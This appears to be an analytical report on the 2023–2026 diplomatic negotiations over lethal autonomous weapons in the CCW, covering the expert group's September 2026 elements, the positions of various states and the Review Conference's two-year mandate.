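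The Arms Trade Treaty shows that the Assembly can adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked. Its membership is less encouraging, since it binds only China among the five military powers whose votes matter most for autonomous weapons. Russia and India never signed it, and the United States and Israel signed without ratifying. China abstained in the 2013 vote but joined in 2020, which shows that a major power may later join a treaty it did not vote for.

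The vote on the Arms Trade Treaty also left some states aggrieved. Ten years later, at the committee meeting that approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons, Cuba was still complaining of a "premature vote". Iran said that calls to join the treaty were unacceptable because states had not adopted it by consensus. Both countries might have stayed out anyway, since they had other objections to the text.

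Egypt, Iran and Pakistan criticised the Convention on Cluster Munitions because it was negotiated outside the UN, and Egypt criticised the mine ban treaty for the same reason. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated in the General Assembly would at least avoid that criticism.

When the Arms Trade Treaty reached the General Assembly in 2013, governments had spent years negotiating it and had a complete text to vote on. They had no comparable text on autonomous weapons, and the closest was the set of elements that the Group of Governmental Experts was still drafting in Geneva.

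## The CCW negotiations and the missed deadline

Governments in the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for nine years when Guterres called for a treaty. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The Group adopted a report at its session of 15 to 19 May 2023, a week after Guterres published his report on protecting civilians. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the experts concluded that states must comply with international law throughout the life of such weapons. States already had that duty, and the Group did not propose a treaty.

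Later that year the CCW's parties gave the Group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording pointed towards an agreement of some kind, but let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there should be one. The parties asked the Group to finish preferably by the end of 2025 (United Nations (2025) repeats the instruction). That would have left a year for negotiations before Guterres's deadline, but the Group took until September 2026.

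The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met for ten days a year under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. From the second session of 2024, delegates worked on his "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. By October 2025 they still disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons and about human control. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) warned that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026.

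Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year. When the March 2026 session opened, just over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the week more than 70 did, because a group of African states had joined them, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Stop Killer Robots counted 66 of the CCW's 128 parties among them.

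The consensus rule prevented that majority from opening negotiations, and the CCW was already struggling with routine business. At the parties' yearly meeting in November 2024, Russia took the floor six times on the agenda and the rules of procedure before delegates switched to an informal format, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reported that delegates skipped the general debate and that the meeting's Ugandan president said his nomination had depended on a shortened format.

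### The elements agreed in September 2026

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half of the mandate left. On Friday evening he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and the Group adopted its report by consensus that night.

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises the weapons. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft of the previous December, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon would still count if an operator set the target parameters in advance.

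The final version also covers weapons based on what they can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch explained that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the Group had considered proposals based on them but had not adopted them. A navy therefore could not exempt a missile-defence gun just by calling it defensive, although several governments had wanted missile defences left out.

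He also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have chosen. If an officer locates a particular column of tanks and launches a munition at it, the munition may fall outside the characterisation because the officer has chosen the group. If the officer instead sends the munition into a valley to look for any tank, the software chooses targets within a class, and the weapon counts as autonomous. Some cases in between will be hard to classify, such as when the column has scattered among other vehicles by the time the munition arrives.

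Delegations disagreed about what the report prohibits. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes their discussion at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, in the week after the report was adopted. France said the report contained "clear prohibitions" and confirmed the two-tier approach. Cuba regretted that negotiators had deleted prohibitions and that the two tiers were missing. Brazil complained that the final version did not even recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited.

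The ICRC's account helps to reconcile France's view with those of Cuba and Brazil. The ICRC acknowledged that the Group had developed a structure of prohibitions and restrictions, but said the report restates general rules of humanitarian law without turning them into specific guidance for people who build and use the weapons. The text contains neither of the two bans the ICRC had proposed, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. France was probably describing the structure, while Cuba and Brazil were looking for new or sharper bans within it.

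The report goes further on human control, requiring "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. It describes how people exercise them and affirms that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It also calls for measures against bias and for ways to make a weapon's use and likely effects understandable. Italy noted that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye put on record that the text does not require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within mission limits a person has already authorised. On Türkiye's reading, a commander could satisfy the requirement largely through decisions made before launch, an arrangement that worries the ICRC.

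Several safeguards did not survive the final week or had never won enough support:

- requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened;
- human authorisation for material changes to a weapon's mission or targets;
- new legal reviews after someone modifies a system;
- references to ethics.

The United States said the Group had needed more time on some subjects, including the review of modified systems, but a lack of time does not explain all of the losses. Brazil pointed out that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version of the rolling text, and Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute.

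Another paragraph, which Austria said covered manufacturing among other things, shows how hard the drafting was. On 3 September the chair told delegates that some of them rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken states' existing duties. He deleted the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

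The surviving text uses "must" in several places. Türkiye accepted the word only as describing duties each state already has, and repeated that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The report creates no obligations. It recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the Group should continue.

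### What governments wanted next

By September, states were mostly arguing about whether the next mandate should be to negotiate or to keep discussing, and whether the result should be binding. The table combines what governments said at the September meeting with press accounts of the November conference.

| State or group | Next step | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiations | Binding |
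| European Union | "Ambitious negotiating mandate" | Open |
| France | Negotiations if possible, otherwise whatever could win consensus | Part binding, part non-binding |
| Germany | Further work on an instrument | "International instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| United Kingdom | New mandate with broad support | Resisted binding rules, according to EU diplomats |
| United States | Five more years of talks | Non-binding |
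| India | More deliberation and exchange of national practice | No form specified in September |
| China | Any mandate that all parties accept | No form specified in September |
| Russia | Further discussion | No new rules needed |

In its September statement, which was only a few sentences long, China supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the CCW and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus. That position is compatible with a treaty, guidelines or more discussion, so it is weak evidence that China belongs to either camp.

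The United States was more accommodating in September than in November. In September, its delegate expected a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, proposed subgroups for legal and technical questions, and spoke of the work needed "to develop an instrument". Russia was willing to renew the Group only as a forum for discussion, and it still objected to new restrictions.

Supporters of a treaty worried most about a simple renewal of the old mandate. Panama suggested that, if the Group was going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days a year. The ICRC told delegates that the mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument. Norway wanted negotiations to aim for a binding text but also to allow guidelines and other practical measures. It argued that unresolved technical questions were no reason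 to wait, because in the early 2000s CCW parties had negotiated rules on explosive remnants of war with technical experts meeting alongside the diplomats.

Singapore gave the best argument for waiting. It said that many people see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out.

### The Review Conference

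The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026, with the Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni presiding. Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda that day over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The observers included civil society groups and the European Union, which is not itself a party, although its member states are. The conference could not formally begin its work without an agenda, so delegates discussed the substance in informal talks, which Russia's objection could not block.

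Seven states, the first group in the table, had proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. The United States instead proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called restrictions or bans "premature", according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, drew on Politico and NPR reports to describe what happened in private. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had joined the United States in resisting binding rules. France asked for a "hybrid document" combining binding and non-binding parts. These accounts come from participants who have an interest in how they are seen, but Türkiye had already stated its opposition openly in September.

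Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The number overstates firm support because it includes governments that were only open to a binding protocol. Such governments may also accept a political declaration, especially late on the last night of the talks. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a wire report in Geo News, put the number of states backing binding rules within a short time at around 100, which is also best read as an upper estimate.

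The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but delegates kept negotiating until negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The decision commits states to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within the framework of humanitarian law, and gives the Group of Governmental Experts until 2028 to present its results. According to Politico, as relayed by Stanciuc, the text does not mention binding rules but does not exclude them either. The conference's draft final report also included estimated costs for the Group's work in 2027 and put the subject on the provisional agenda of a meeting of the parties in 2028.

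The states therefore missed Guterres's deadline by at least two years. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, described 2026 as his date for launching negotiations, a common confusion about his call. Whether the states met even that easier target depends on what "elaborate" means in the Geneva decision. In UN practice it can mean writing a treaty. The General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the finished convention in 2024. But the Geneva decision names only an instrument, not a convention as the cybercrime mandate did.

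### Progress or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could view it favorably or unfavorably, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. She urged governments to start work as early as the following Monday. A diplomat who attended the talks told a wire reporter that the military powers had put up many obstacles to a protocol, but that it "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

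The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The wording partly supports the optimists. From 2023 to 2026 the Group could only formulate elements of an instrument, and now it is to work on the instrument itself. Two years is also much closer to what treaty supporters wanted than the five years the United States proposed. But the critics are right about legal form, which mattered most to Guterres. A detailed but voluntary code of conduct would fulfil the new mandate as well as a treaty would, and the governments that resisted binding rules in November can resist them again in 2028.

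### How consensus shaped the result

The consensus rule affected the procedure, the September text and the final bargain. Russia alone could hold up the agenda. A few delegations could remove language that had been in the draft for two years, because the chair needed everyone's agreement to produce any report.

The effect on the final bargain was less direct. The Group's mandate was expiring, so if the conference had failed to agree, the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty had more to lose from that than states content with existing law, which explains the late concessions. But the opponents probably did not want the talks to collapse either. Russia and the United States preferred the CCW to other forums, and a collapse would have strengthened the case for moving to the General Assembly, where they have no veto. This may be why they accepted a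 two-year mandate to work on an instrument.

The case for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations and gives weight to whatever they accept. In September the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined a report affirming that control and human judgment are necessary. Other governments can now quote that statement to them more effectively than they could quote a text these states had voted against. The consensus rule has also produced bans, including the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, a weapon that no army yet relied on.

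Consensus has worked less well for weapons that armies already value. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but could not agree to ban them, and supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty the next year. Autonomous weapons are closer to mines than to blinding lasers in this respect, because several militaries are investing heavily in them.

The veto also raises a problem of principle, because it lets one government stop others from using the convention to make rules for themselves. A government can avoid unwanted obligations without a veto by declining to join a protocol. Defenders of consensus can cite Singapore's point about the leading producers, which is a good reason to try hard for their agreement but does not justify letting one state block the agenda.

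In September, Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention as a possible way around part of the problem. The article allows any party to propose a new protocol and requires the UN to convene a conference on it if a majority of parties agree. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate would be just enough for a majority, so they could open negotiations without Russia's consent. Adopting a protocol would be harder, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt it in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.
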